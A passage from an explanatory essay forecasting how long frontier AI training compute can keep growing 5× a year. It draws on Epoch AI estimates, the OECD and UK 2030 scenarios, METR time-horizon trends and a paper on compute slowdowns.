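For the starting share, Epoch AI estimates that a frontier training run occupies about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity. This is consistent with xAI's Colossus 1, whose 200,000 H100s were about 2.9% of the world total at the end of 2024. From 2.5%, a single run would need the whole world's capacity in

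ln(1 ÷ 0.025) ÷ ln(5 ÷ 2.5) ≈ 5.3 years

or by early 2031, counting from autumn 2025. It would need as much computing power as the industry sells in a year slightly sooner, in spring 2030, because at this growth rate a year's sales make up about 60% of the total.

Based on the chips that companies held in early 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run could use about 26% of the world's total, with a range of 16% to 40%. The next table gives the dates for both limits and shows how those dates change if one assumption is different.

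| Assumption | Run needs 26% of world capacity | Run needs all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Run grows 5× a year, supply 2.5× | early 2029 | early 2031 |
| Runs also lengthen 1.4× a year for two years | early 2030 | end of 2031 |
| Supply grows 3.3× a year | spring 2031 | mid-2034 |
| Run grows only 4× a year | autumn 2030 | mid-2033 |

Longer training runs get more total work from the same chips, but they delay the limit by only about a year. Faster chip production delays it more but is expensive. If performance per dollar keeps improving 1.49× a year, even growth of 2.5× a year requires spending to grow about 1.7× a year. At that rate, spending by the five large data centre companies would rise from about $755 billion in 2026 to about $6 trillion in 2030. Funding could therefore fall short before any single training run used a quarter of the world's chips.

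The calculation also assumes that the compute used in the largest training run keeps growing 5× a year, which may no longer be true. Available estimates suggest that it only doubled in the 14 months between Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra, while the world's computing capacity grew faster. Unless the newer run was much shorter, it used a smaller share of that capacity. If growth in the largest run has slowed, a worldwide chip shortage is unlikely to be the reason.

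A company's own supply of compute may limit it sooner. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's later estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the 16 million that were probably running. The rest serves smaller AI companies, scientific models, and systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. So the leading developers can grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its chips.

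That can't last long either. Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's AI compute, and that their compute quadruples each year while the total triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the industry's. For the whole industry's compute to quadruple each year, spending would have to rise about 2.7× a year. It would go from $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $7 trillion in 2029, around 7% of current world GDP. Epoch thinks this would be possible only if AI were already greatly speeding up economic growth. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* similarly predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029 unless AI is an enormous commercial success.

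Training also uses chips that could be serving users. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* summarises a May 2026 finding that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Developers still have a reason to train larger models, because a better model needs less inference compute to reach the same quality. Epoch AI gives the example of a company that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If ten times as much training compute cuts inference compute by a factor of ten, the company can get the same results with 10 units for each, or 20 in total instead of 101. But a company short of chips may have to serve paying customers first.

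### The OECD and British scenarios

Governments have mostly used scenarios instead of single forecasts. In the OECD paper, Hobbs and colleagues describe four scenarios for 2030, in which AI progress has stalled, slowed, continued at its recent pace or accelerated. They drew on trends in compute, data and abilities, and they treat all four as plausible without assigning probabilities. That is defensible, since there is no track record for estimating how likely investors are to spend trillions of dollars or how likely AI is to take over AI research. But the scenarios are less informative than OpenAI's failed forecast, because they range from a standstill to rapid acceleration and almost any outcome would fit one of them.

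In 2023, the UK Government Office for Science published five scenarios for AI in 2030. They vary AI's abilities along with other uncertainties, including who controls the systems, how safe they are, how widely people use them and how well countries cooperate. One, "AI Disrupts the Workforce", is mainly about jobs, and another, "AI Wild West", is about widespread misuse. This range makes the five scenarios more useful for planning policy than the OECD's four, but harder to compare with a trend line. In the least ambitious, "AI Disappoints", AI in 2030 is only slightly ahead of the systems of 2023, a level the models of 2026 have already far exceeded.

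Which OECD scenario fits 2026 depends on the measure, though progress has clearly not stalled so far. Epoch's index of abilities has stayed close to the line it has followed since late 2024, which fits "continues". METR's time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, compared with seven months over the longer trend, which fits "accelerates". The largest known training run fits "slows". The scenarios are about what AI can do, so the first two measures are more relevant, and the results so far lie between "continues" and "accelerates".

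### Whether abilities would slow along with compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay gains in AI's abilities. In its model, the time horizon depends on training compute and on algorithms, and developers need compute for the experiments that improve algorithms. Because compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that the growth of time horizons is proportional to the growth of compute. Using OpenAI's projections of its compute, the paper estimates that AI would reach a one-month horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extrapolation of the trend suggests.

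The delay is much smaller for targets that are already close. If compute growth fell from 5× to 2.5× a year, it would be 57% as fast on a logarithmic scale, and a doubling time of 3.6 months would become 6.3 months. Going from a one-week to a one-month horizon at 50% reliability takes about two doublings, which would take about 13 months instead of seven.

The results of 2026 fit the model only loosely. Time horizons grew faster than before, although the compute used in the largest known training run grew more slowly. The model could still be right if time horizons depend on the total compute a company uses for research and training, which kept growing quickly at OpenAI at least through 2025. One year of uncertain compute estimates is not enough to tell.

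The main counterargument is that AI could improve AI without more chips, which Whitfill and colleagues' assumptions rule out. Suppose an AI system can do an AI researcher's job, and a software improvement lets the same chips run twice as many copies of it. Twice as many researchers then look for the next improvement. If that improvement takes less than twice as much work as the last, it arrives sooner and progress keeps speeding up, but if it takes more than that, it arrives later and the effect fades.

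Epoch AI considers this hard to rule out and an important way progress could exceed its forecasts. Its projection assumes that better algorithms and more compute depend on each other, as they did with the Transformer. If the value of other important ideas also becomes clear only in large experiments, AI systems doing research would have to wait for chips just as human researchers do.

AI agents can already write much of the code for such experiments, but METR's trial with new AI evaluations suggests that they are less reliable at deciding what is worth testing. AI therefore probably speeds up parts of AI research, but there is little evidence yet that it can replace the growth in compute.

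If algorithms improved faster, training compute might grow more slowly, because developers would have more reason to keep training runs short. In the formula for the best run length, raising algorithmic progress from 3× to 10× a year shortens the run from 8.6 months to about 4.6. Developers could then use less compute for each model while the models improved faster, so slower growth in training compute would not by itself mean that progress in AI was slowing.
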